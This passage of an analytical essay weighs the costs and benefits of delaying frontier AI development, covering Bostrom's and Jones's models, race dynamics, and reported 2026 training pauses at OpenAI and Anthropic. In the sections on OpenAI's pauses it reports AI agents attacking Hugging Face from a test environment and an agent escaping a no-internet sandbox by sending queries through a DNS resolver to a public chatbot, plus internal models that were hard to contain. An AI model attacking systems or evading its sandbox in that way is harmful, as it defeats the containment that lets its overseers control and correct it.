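| Waiting adds a 0.2 per cent chance of some other catastrophe that kills everyone | 0.95 points |
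| Future generations count fully | Less than 0.0000001 points |
| The delay yields no safety progress | Waiting never pays |

The two rows about years of life differ because people who die in a given year are mostly old. If medicine could give them only ten more years, each would lose ten years by dying during the delay, while the average person would lose about 40 years in an extinction. If everyone could live for another 1,400 years, an old person who died during the delay would lose as much as a young one.

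The row on future generations comes from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He argued that people could eventually settle other star systems, and that every year of delay wastes resources that could have supported an enormous number of lives. Losing that whole future would still be far worse than starting it late, because galaxies last for billions of years and a realistic delay lasts for years or decades. He calculated that reducing the risk of such a loss by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

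Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, object that this argument would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which democratic governments can't impose. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. The example above partly supports their view, since a delay can be worthwhile even if we count only people alive today.

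### How long to wait

Bostrom's 2026 paper counts only existing people and supports a much shorter wait. He compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. If people have 40 years left without the system and 1,400 with it, launching at once raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that the system kills everyone is below 97 per cent. If the system would add only 20 years, the limit is 33 per cent.

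Those figures compare launching now with never launching, which is rarely the real choice. Bostrom therefore also works out the best time to launch. In the simplest version, people die at a rate *m* before the launch and at a lower rate *m*₁ after a successful one, while safety work reduces the risk *p* at a steady rate *k*. Waiting slightly longer improves everyone's chance of surviving the launch by *kp*. It also costs the lives of those who die first, at a rate of *m*(1 − *p*), less a small allowance *m*₁ for the ordinary life that people enjoy while they wait. The best moment to launch is when the two are equal:

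$$kp = m(1-p) - m_1 \;\Rightarrow\; p^* = \frac{m - m_1}{k + m}$$

If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, *p*\* is 18.6 per cent, and Bostrom's answer is to wait eight months.

This answer depends heavily on the death rate. To get a life expectancy of 40 years from a constant rate, Bostrom has to assume that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, more than three times the real figure. Real death rates are low for most people now and rise as they age, so his simple model exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. The table shows the results of the same equation with other rates, starting from a 20 per cent risk. The last row counts only humanity's survival and assumes, for illustration, a 0.1 per cent chance each year that something else wipes out humanity.

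| What each year of waiting costs | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of people die (Bostrom) | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 0.75% of people die (the actual rate) | Launch now | 11 years | 4.4 years |
| 0.1% chance of extinction from another cause | 79 years | 29 years | 7 years |

The 11 years would be closer to ten if the calculation accounted for today's population aging. Either way, correcting one input lengthens the pause from months to about a decade. If safety progress is slow, people who care about their own lives stop waiting, because they would probably die before the system became much safer, while someone who cares only about humanity's survival waits longer.

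The equation also shows why people might disagree out of self-interest. Bostrom based his 1,400 years on the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties. They are unlikely to die soon, so nearly any safety progress justifies waiting. But if the AI's risk falls by a tenth each year, somebody with a 10 per cent annual chance of dying should accept a 48 per cent risk rather than keep waiting. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst-off shortens the best delay.

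In Bostrom's more elaborate models, safety work speeds up once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then study it directly. In one scenario, the risk falls at 70 per cent a year for about four months, at 25 per cent for the next year, and at 5 per cent after that. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best pause is 1.3 years, ending when the rate drops to 5 per cent. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice to pause late rather than early seems sound, but the length of the pause depends on the assumed rates, and nobody has measured the real ones.

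By the end of that pause, the risk would still be about 10 per cent. A developer following a cost-benefit rule might therefore stop waiting while the system is still millions of times more dangerous than Russell's limits for extinction allow. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In *full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström nevertheless reads it as a case for accelerating AI, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

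### Money, longer lives and the value of safety

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster economic growth. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, supposes that AI raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year but carries a one-time chance δ of killing everyone. Using it makes sense if

$$(1-\delta)\,U_{\text{with AI}} > U_{\text{without AI}}$$

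where *U* is the total well-being that people can expect. The answer depends on how quickly extra money stops improving people's lives, which economists describe with a number called γ. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. At higher values, well-being has a ceiling that no amount of money can raise.

| γ | Highest acceptable risk, lifespans unchanged | Highest acceptable risk, AI halves the death rate |
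|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

At γ = 2, even infinite wealth raises the limit only to 7.1 per cent if people live no longer than before. Longer lives matter much more than wealth, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

When Jones gives future generations much more weight in the version with infinite wealth, the limit at γ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if lifespans stay the same, but rises to 91 per cent if AI halves the death rate. The rise seems to contradict Bostrom's argument from 2003 only because the two make different comparisons. Jones compares using AI with never using it, which would deny longer lives to every later generation. Bostrom compared an early start with a late one, and later generations lose very little from a late start.

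A risk below Jones's limit doesn't necessarily mean that a developer should go ahead now. At γ = 2 with longer lives, a 20 per cent risk is acceptable, but if another year's work would halve it, launching today would still be a bad mistake. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk can fall no further. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to allow pauses. After a later correction to the code, the results included some cases, missed originally, in which some pause was better than none.

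*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates what safety is worth in money. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person ($85,000). Jones's main case assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction over the next decade. Safety spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. Across 10 million simulations with other values, the best amount averaged 8.1 per cent of output. In a third of them it was zero, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

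The United States gave up about 4 per cent of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic. A delay that cost as much would come to $3,400 per person. If each life is valued at $10 million, the delay would be worth that cost if it cut the risk of extinction by at least 0.034 percentage points. The deaths that a system might have prevented are a much larger cost. At the same value per life, losing 0.75 per cent of people costs $75,000 per person. A company's lost revenue is therefore a minor item in this calculation, and the main argument against waiting depends on whether the system would save many lives soon.

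### When standing still is dangerous too

The models so far mostly treat the world without the new system as fairly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that people already live with nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, and that stopping progress would leave them with those dangers indefinitely. In their basic model, each level of technology carries some risk per year. If that risk is 0.2 per cent, the total is about 10 per cent if humanity takes 50 years to reach safer technology, but about 5 per cent if it takes 25.

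Faster growth can also help indirectly, because richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Risk might then rise at first and fall later, as pollution has in some countries. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

This is a good argument against freezing all technology, but it applies much less to delaying one superhuman system, because much of the danger probably comes from creating and releasing the system rather than from living for years at a given level of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that if each new technology is a gamble with fixed odds, reaching it sooner doesn't change the odds. If the odds improve with time, reaching it sooner makes them worse.

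They give their own example in which faster technological growth is disastrous. Suppose the danger each year is $A_t/(1+t)^2$, where $A_t$ is the level of technology and the divisor represents safety measures that improve with time, however fast technology advances. If $A_t$ grows as $(1+t)^{0.5}$, the total danger over all time is 2, and humanity's chance of surviving is $e^{-2}$, or about 14 per cent. If $A_t$ grows as $(1+t)^{1.5}$, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. AI safety may well resemble this example if, as Pachocki observed, training improves easily measured abilities fastest.

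The optimistic results also assume that somebody chooses safety policy sensibly for everyone. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader objects that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they become. Competing AI companies are in a similar position.

### When rivals carry on

In their 2013 paper *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this competition as a race between several teams to build a powerful AI. Each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions, and the winner's precautions determine whether the result is safe. More teams, and more hostility between them, can increase the danger. So can better information about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is just behind can see that taking fewer precautions could put it ahead. Publishing capability scores,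 as OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to do, might therefore make a race more dangerous unless the scores support a common limit.

An invented case shows what a pause might achieve. The leading company could launch today with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and each month of safety work would take off half a percentage point. Its rival is three months behind and more careless, with a risk of 15 per cent. If the first system launched settles everyone's fate, the results are:

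| What the companies do | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| The leader launches at once | 10% |
| The leader waits just under three months | About 8.5% |
| The leader waits a year and the rival doesn't | 15% |
| Both wait a year and the leader then launches | 4% |

The leading developer gains by pausing for as long as its lead lasts, but pausing alone for longer than that does harm. Bostrom considers a pause within the lead relatively attractive because it needs no regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. He also notes that it is unclear who currently leads, and that the lead is probably only a few months.

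The result changes if every system can cause a catastrophe independently. If both companies eventually launch, the leader with a 10 per cent risk and the rival with 15 per cent, the combined risk is 23.5 per cent. If the leader waits a year and reduces its own risk to 4 per cent, the total falls to 18.4 per cent, even if the rival never pauses. A company that says its restraint would be pointless therefore assumes that only the first system matters. That may be true of a superintelligence that could quickly stop all others, but it is less convincing for systems like those of late 2026, several of which have already misbehaved separately.

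A shared rule removes the penalty for waiting only if each company believes that the others are obeying it, because a company that cheated could win the race. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both countries might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that the biggest data centres were idle. He also lists ways a government pause could backfire. Work could move to less careful countries or into secret military projects, and chips and algorithms could keep improving, so that progress jumped dangerously when the pause ended. These possibilities count towards *R*, the harm that waiting adds, and a badly designed rule could make *R* larger than the gain in safety.

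### What the time is for

Research is the most obvious use of a delay, and the only one the simple models include. A delay for research helps only if the research gets done. A company that holds back a release while its staff train a more capable successor may add to the danger. Holding back a release also does little about the risks of internal use. Developers should stop waiting for research when the risk is no longer falling fast enough to justify more delay. This may be hard to judge if AI systems did the research and people can't tell whether it was sound.

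Outside checks reduce risk only by helping developers avoid launching unsafe systems. Suppose half of all systems are sound, with a 1 per cent risk, and half have a hidden flaw, with a 30 per cent risk. Without a check, the average risk of launching is 15.5 per cent. If a check catches three-quarters of the flawed systems and clears all the sound ones, the average risk among those that pass is 6.8 per cent. METR's examination of Anthropic took eleven weeks, a delay equivalent to at most 0.16 percentage points of risk in the worked example. A check this good would easily be worth that wait, unless the company would launch regardless of the result.

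Tests can shorten a delay as well as lengthen it. The tests in Bostrom's models are weak, since a system with a 20 per cent risk passes each one 80 per cent of the time, but they raised expected well-being in two scenarios. In one, they lengthened the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and cut the risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In the other, they cut the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years by clearing promising systems early, while the average risk rose slightly, from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent.

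Waiting to build defences helps most against misuse. Software makers can repair flaws before criminals get a model that finds them, and health agencies can stockpile vaccines and set up systems for detecting new diseases. It is fairly clear when such a delay can end, because people can check whether the repairs and stockpiles exist. Developers could also shorten the delay by giving defenders early access to the model. Building defences is a weaker reason to wait if the danger is a superhuman system with its own aims, since nobody can list the attacks it might invent.

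A delay to seek agreement between states may achieve nothing directly and still be worth more than other kinds of delay. In the race example, the leading company could use its three months for research and cut the risk from 10 to 8.5 per cent. Or it could help negotiate a rule that makes both companies wait a year, which would cut the risk to 4 per cent. Ignoring what is lost by waiting longer, negotiation is the better use of the time if it has more than a one in four chance of success. The company could do both, though, since researchers and diplomats are mostly different people.

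## Who thinks commercial delay is justified, and what companies have done

Most people in this debate accept that waiting has drawbacks, but they disagree about how dangerous the next systems are, how long it would take to make them safe, and what rivals would do in the meantime. Some want AI development to stop, some want companies to slow down together, and some want no delay at all. Since July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have delayed some of their own work, so outsiders can compare what their leaders recommend with what the companies have given up.

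### Stop until people know how to build it safely

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the development of more capable AI worldwide. Their book proposes a treaty that would put large collections of AI chips under international monitoring, so nobody could train a more powerful system in secret. If they are right that alignment has to work the first time, a company that only slows down will face the same danger later. The halt could end once people understood AI well enough to expect success on the first attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think researchers are close to that, and one route they favour is using biotechnology to make people smarter first.

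Such a treaty would probably get harder to enforce. If chips and training methods kept improving, developers could build the forbidden system in a smaller and cheaper data centre each year. Yudkowsky and Soares would also restrict research into better training methods, but that research is much harder for inspectors to detect than a data centre.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 50 km/h would still be reckless, so the driver has to stop. He doesn't say when the driver could set off again, but presumably it would be once the fog has lifted enough to show where the edge is. Researchers could go on studying existing models during a pause, which seems to weaken the possible objection that a stopped driver learns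 nothing about the road.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, wants a pause followed by a long slowdown. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI's help. Making the risk very small would therefore take many years. The United States is not many years ahead of China, so a slowdown that long probably needs an international agreement.

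Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing the race, while the government tried to slow China down. The goal is to prevent anyone from building AI that could threaten humanity's existence until people know with high confidence how to build it safely.

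This plan at least covers the case in which China refuses. Its weakness is that the United States would start by giving up part of its lead, before it knew whether China would respond. It would lose more of its lead the longer the talks lasted, and arms control talks often take years.

### Whether one company should stop alone

Häggström goes further than Lifland's plan requires. He thinks it obvious that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever their competitors do. Supporters call this position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". In November 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander publicly argued against it, and Mowshowitz and the programmer Vitalik Buterin replied in its defence.

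Roger Dearnaley sets out a case against stopping alone in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Suppose Anthropic's leaders think AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if their company builds the crucial system quickly, but a 60 per cent chance if somebody else does. Leaving the race would then be a bad bet, even though a 20 per cent chance of disaster is frightening.

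The argument leaves out how stopping might affect other people. Suppose Anthropic has an even chance of getting there first. If it carries on, the chance of a good outcome is the average of the two figures, 70 per cent. If it leaves and nothing else changes, the chance is 60 per cent. But its departure might shock governments into imposing a general slowdown, which might raise the chance to 95 per cent. Stopping would then be the better choice if it had more than about a 29 per cent chance of causing the slowdown. People who disagree about SURA may be disagreeing about how likely stopping is to cause a slowdown, which nobody knows how to estimate.

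Another weakness of Dearnaley's argument is that every company can use it. If the leaders of three companies each believe theirs is the 80 per cent company, all three carry on, and at least two are wrong. The argument would be more convincing from a company that had asked outsiders to compare its safety with its rivals'.

### Slow down together

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wants both voluntary delay and common rules. He writes that the present calls for "extreme caution" and that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but he believes broader interventions are also required. He has warned that no lab can responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reports that Pachocki expects and hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies have shared safety bars. The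 delay would end once those bars exist and a system meets them.

Critics can easily point to the conduct of Pachocki's employer, OpenAI. He published the essay three days after OpenAI released Astra, and on the same day as the figures showing how much AI was speeding up the company's research. By mid-August, the median researcher there was using more than $600 worth of computing a day to run agents. Pachocki is also counting on automated alignment research, and Mowshowitz responds that an AI able to do this research would closely resemble one able to improve itself. A company could therefore spend a slowdown building the self-improving AI it was worried about.

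Altman and Brockman want AI to increase what people can do, and they treat this as a reason both to keep building it and to set shared limits on how far it exceeds people. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. According to Constantin, they think careful labs need shared rules so that they don't fall behind. Under their proposal, a developer that reached a limit would wait until it could show that its safeguards were sufficient, but nobody has set a limit yet.

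Amodei made his case in two essays. In September, he wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone significantly, so using them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Researchers can learn from the ways current models misbehave, so he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

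Amodei changed his mind partly because of the Hugging Face attack. He worries that a swarm of agents as badly aligned as the one behind that attack, but more capable, could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months by infecting huge numbers of computers. His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He wants a law that blocks models from passing certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as quoted by Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Under such a law, a delay would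 have no fixed length and would last until safety caught up.

Lifland objects that safety will not catch up within a year or two. His group would rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research, and thinks thresholds tied to safety arguments are currently the wrong way to slow AI down. He does support giving the government power to block a model, but expects each decision to involve contested judgement, given the state of risk assessment. A cap on computing power would not require anyone to judge whether a model is safe, but it would also slow useful and harmless research.

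Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a more basic objection to Anthropic's strategy, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". The idea is that a leading company adopts good safety practices, and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy them. Amodei admits that being in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz considers this a poor trade because even the best current practices are nowhere near good enough for superintelligence. In his view, the strategy speeds Anthropic's competitors towards superintelligence without leading them to adopt practices that would make it safe.

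### Sell nothing until the system is safe

After leaving OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever chose a different form of delay, which was to sell nothing until he had built a safe superintelligence. In June 2024, he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, and announced that this would be the company's first and only product. Having nothing else to sell would free the company from short-term commercial pressure. Investors seemed willing to wait for revenue, and valued the company at $32 billion in 2025.

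The founders put off sales until the company had a superintelligence that it considered safe, but they planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure that safety stayed ahead. The company would therefore judge the system's safety without any experience of it, or of weaker versions, in public use.

Sutskever has since become less sure of this. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he still saw some advantage in going straight to superintelligence, since a company that does so can stay out of the daily competition for customers. But he said he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually and in advance. He argued that people find it hard to imagine very powerful AI, so they may need to see it before they take it seriously. He also pointed to aircraft and the Linux operating system, which became safer because people used them, found the faults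 and fixed them.

This is a good reply to his original plan, because gradual release reveals ordinary mistakes and forms of misuse that the developer's staff didn't think of. But it reveals much less about a system that behaves well until it has real power, though secrecy doesn't help with that either.

### Do not slow down

President Donald Trump is the most powerful opponent of delay. In September 2026, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). He said people wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". He also believes fears about AI are overblown. That same week, though, he had agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI's dangers and coordinate on safety.

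Competition with China is a serious reason not to stop for years without an agreement, but a weaker reason not to wait a few months. A country with a large lead risks less from a short delay than one that is barely ahead, and Amodei argues that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. He also wants tighter controls on chips, which would slow China without speeding up anyone else.

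Defence against other people's AI may be the best argument for continuing to train stronger models, and in Mowshowitz's summary of Pachocki, it is the main one left. If criminals or hostile states will soon have models that are superhuman at breaking into computers, defenders need something at least as good. But defenders need access to strong models whether or not the maker is training a stronger one, so the argument supports early access for hospitals and software makers more clearly than it supports the next training run.

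In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen argued that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths, and he likened deaths that AI could have prevented to a form of murder. Amodei feels some of the same urgency, having lost his father to a disease that became curable a few years later. The number of lives matters a great deal, as the calculation behind delay shows, but Andreessen counts only the people who would die because of delay and leaves out those an AI system could kill.

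The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the danger itself. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new inventions. That leaves time to find and correct problems. They also think people can control an AI system without perfecting its values. Engineers already limit what software may access, monitor it, and build in ways to shut it off.

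Their preferred policy is resilience, which means making society better at absorbing harm from AI, whatever its source. For example, they would strengthen computer security and protection against disease, and collect better evidence about how AI is used and how it fails. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few permitted developers, because those developers would hold too much power and a failure at one of them could do great damage. They prefer policies that would help whether or not AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, and a long halt would have major downsides if it did.

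Much of this is sensible on any view of the risk, and a developer who follows it can also wait. But the events of 2026 count against the argument that slow adoption by businesses gives society time to adapt. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment, so slow adoption protected nobody. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the damage was small and that better computer security would have prevented it. The disagreement would then be about whether security can keep improving as fast as the agents do.

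### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI first stopped training for two weeks in late July, after it discovered the attack on Hugging Face. On August 18, it announced improvements to its sandboxes, the closed environments in which it tests unreleased models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on September 20, an agent being tested on an information-search task was supposed to have no internet access. The agent found that it could use a DNS resolver, a service that turns website names into numerical addresses, and sent queries through it to a public chatbot.

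OpenAI disclosed the escape on September 25 and paused again. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for recursive self-improvement, wrote that the company had stopped "all inference" for its most capable models. Inference means running a model for any purpose, so this unusually broad pause stopped testing, internal use and reinforcement learning.

OpenAI set itself the condition that, before resuming, it had to confirm that it had closed the gap and then have people attack the system to look for others. This condition is more specific than most criteria for ending a delay, and engineers can check it, but it covers only security. Fixing the sandbox doesn't explain why the agent tried to get out. OpenAI told Condon that it expected to have to pause again.

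The July pause also shows the risk of judging a delay by its length. OpenAI had two weeks to improve its controls and announced the results, but an agent got past the improved controls about a month later. Either the pause was too short or the engineers worked on the wrong gaps. An independent examiner with the power to decide when training could resume might have caught the problem, but the agent may have found a weakness that no examiner would have thought of.

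### Anthropic's waiting period and late start

On November 30, Amodei announced two delays at Anthropic. Under one, the company will wait 14 days after it finishes training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research into making later models more capable. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which humans are not involved. Amodei proposes a law that would require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first and let a government agency extend it. Anthropic's shorter wait is an experiment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he described it as a small first step.

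The other delay came before training, when Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, the company had decided that the next generation needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, including better protection for the model's weights. No incident had prompted the decision, and Amodei said Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. The company has also moved more than 100 staff to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

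EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) had already reported a delay, based on the prospectus for Anthropic's November 19 stock market flotation. According to the prospectus, the reason was to protect model weights from theft. This was probably the same delay, and if so, security was probably the more pressing of Amodei's two reasons.

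A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had given anything up, since it might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be spending the six weeks on post-training it would have done anyway. Another replied that a false claim this public would probably lead someone to blow the whistle. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could settle the question if the company let them compare its original training schedule with the new one.

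### How much time these delays gain

Häggström generously assumes that Anthropic will build six more generations of Claude before it loses the ability to stop them. A 14-day wait for each would add up to 84 days. He would normally be delighted to be offered almost three more months of life, but not by a company that could choose to abandon the project.

Even 84 days is probably too many. It assumes that no progress happens during each wait, whereas Anthropic's researchers can carry on with the previous model. Lifland reports estimates from a model of AI progress that allows for this:

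| Delay | Full automation of AI research arrives later by | Automation of nearly all white-collar work arrives later by |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are middle estimates from wide ranges, and they assume that the waiting period lasts throughout the acceleration. The estimates for the longer wait also assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. A company could easily weaken the waiting period by deciding that a new version didn't "advance the frontier".

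The six-week delay looks longer than a waiting period but has less effect. Lifland's group estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the group suspects the true figure is slightly higher. The delay applies only to pretraining, so Anthropic can still improve its methods, its existing models and its plans for the next one. A waiting period affects every generation and interrupts the use of each model to speed up work on its successor.

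The six-week pretraining delay slows AI progress by only two or three days, but using that time to prevent theft of the model might be worth far more. If Anthropic had trained the model in November and somebody had stolen the weights, the thief could have run it without safeguards, and no later delay would have helped. This argument doesn't apply to the 14-day wait, whose whole purpose is to limit speed. Lifland calls that wait "non-negligible" and useful as practice, but wants even the 60 to 90 days made longer.

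### What the delays cost

Companies say delay substantially hurts their business. According to Constantin, OpenAI wrote that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Amodei said that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a complete six-week halt would use up nearly half of it. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue.

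Investors treated the November announcement as good news. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares jumped. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that they rose about 8 per cent in early trading to $98.85, after dipping below their initial price of $83 the week before. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and the prospectus had already disclosed some of the delay, but the rise does not support the idea that shareholders will punish any company that waits six weeks.

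If the delay holds back Anthropic's capabilities by only two or three days, it also uses up only two or three days of the company's lead. A delay long enough to satisfy Lifland would last years, which is longer than any company's lead. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead to follow its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it has to give something up, but adds that at other times it doesn't.

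A delay of a few weeks shows that a company can stop and restart without collapsing, but nothing that has happened so far shows whether it would give up a year's revenue or let a rival overtake it.

### What the companies' own staff say

In July 2026, 1,134 people who work at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to pace AI development. Constantin notes that Pachocki was among them. Many signatories presumably own shares or options in their employers, so a slowdown could cost them money, which makes their warning more credible than the same warning from a competitor. They addressed the government, which could slow every company at once, so they avoided the question of whether their own employers should stop alone.

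Mills reported in Axios on November 24 that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees thought some internal models were unsafe to release. According to the report, these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

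Neither response gave employees a standard for what evidence would be enough to stop a release. Amodei's promise to stop if he ceased to believe in safe AI doesn't help them much, because it concerns the whole technology. Someone could be confident that safe AI is possible and still think that a newly finished model should stay switched off.
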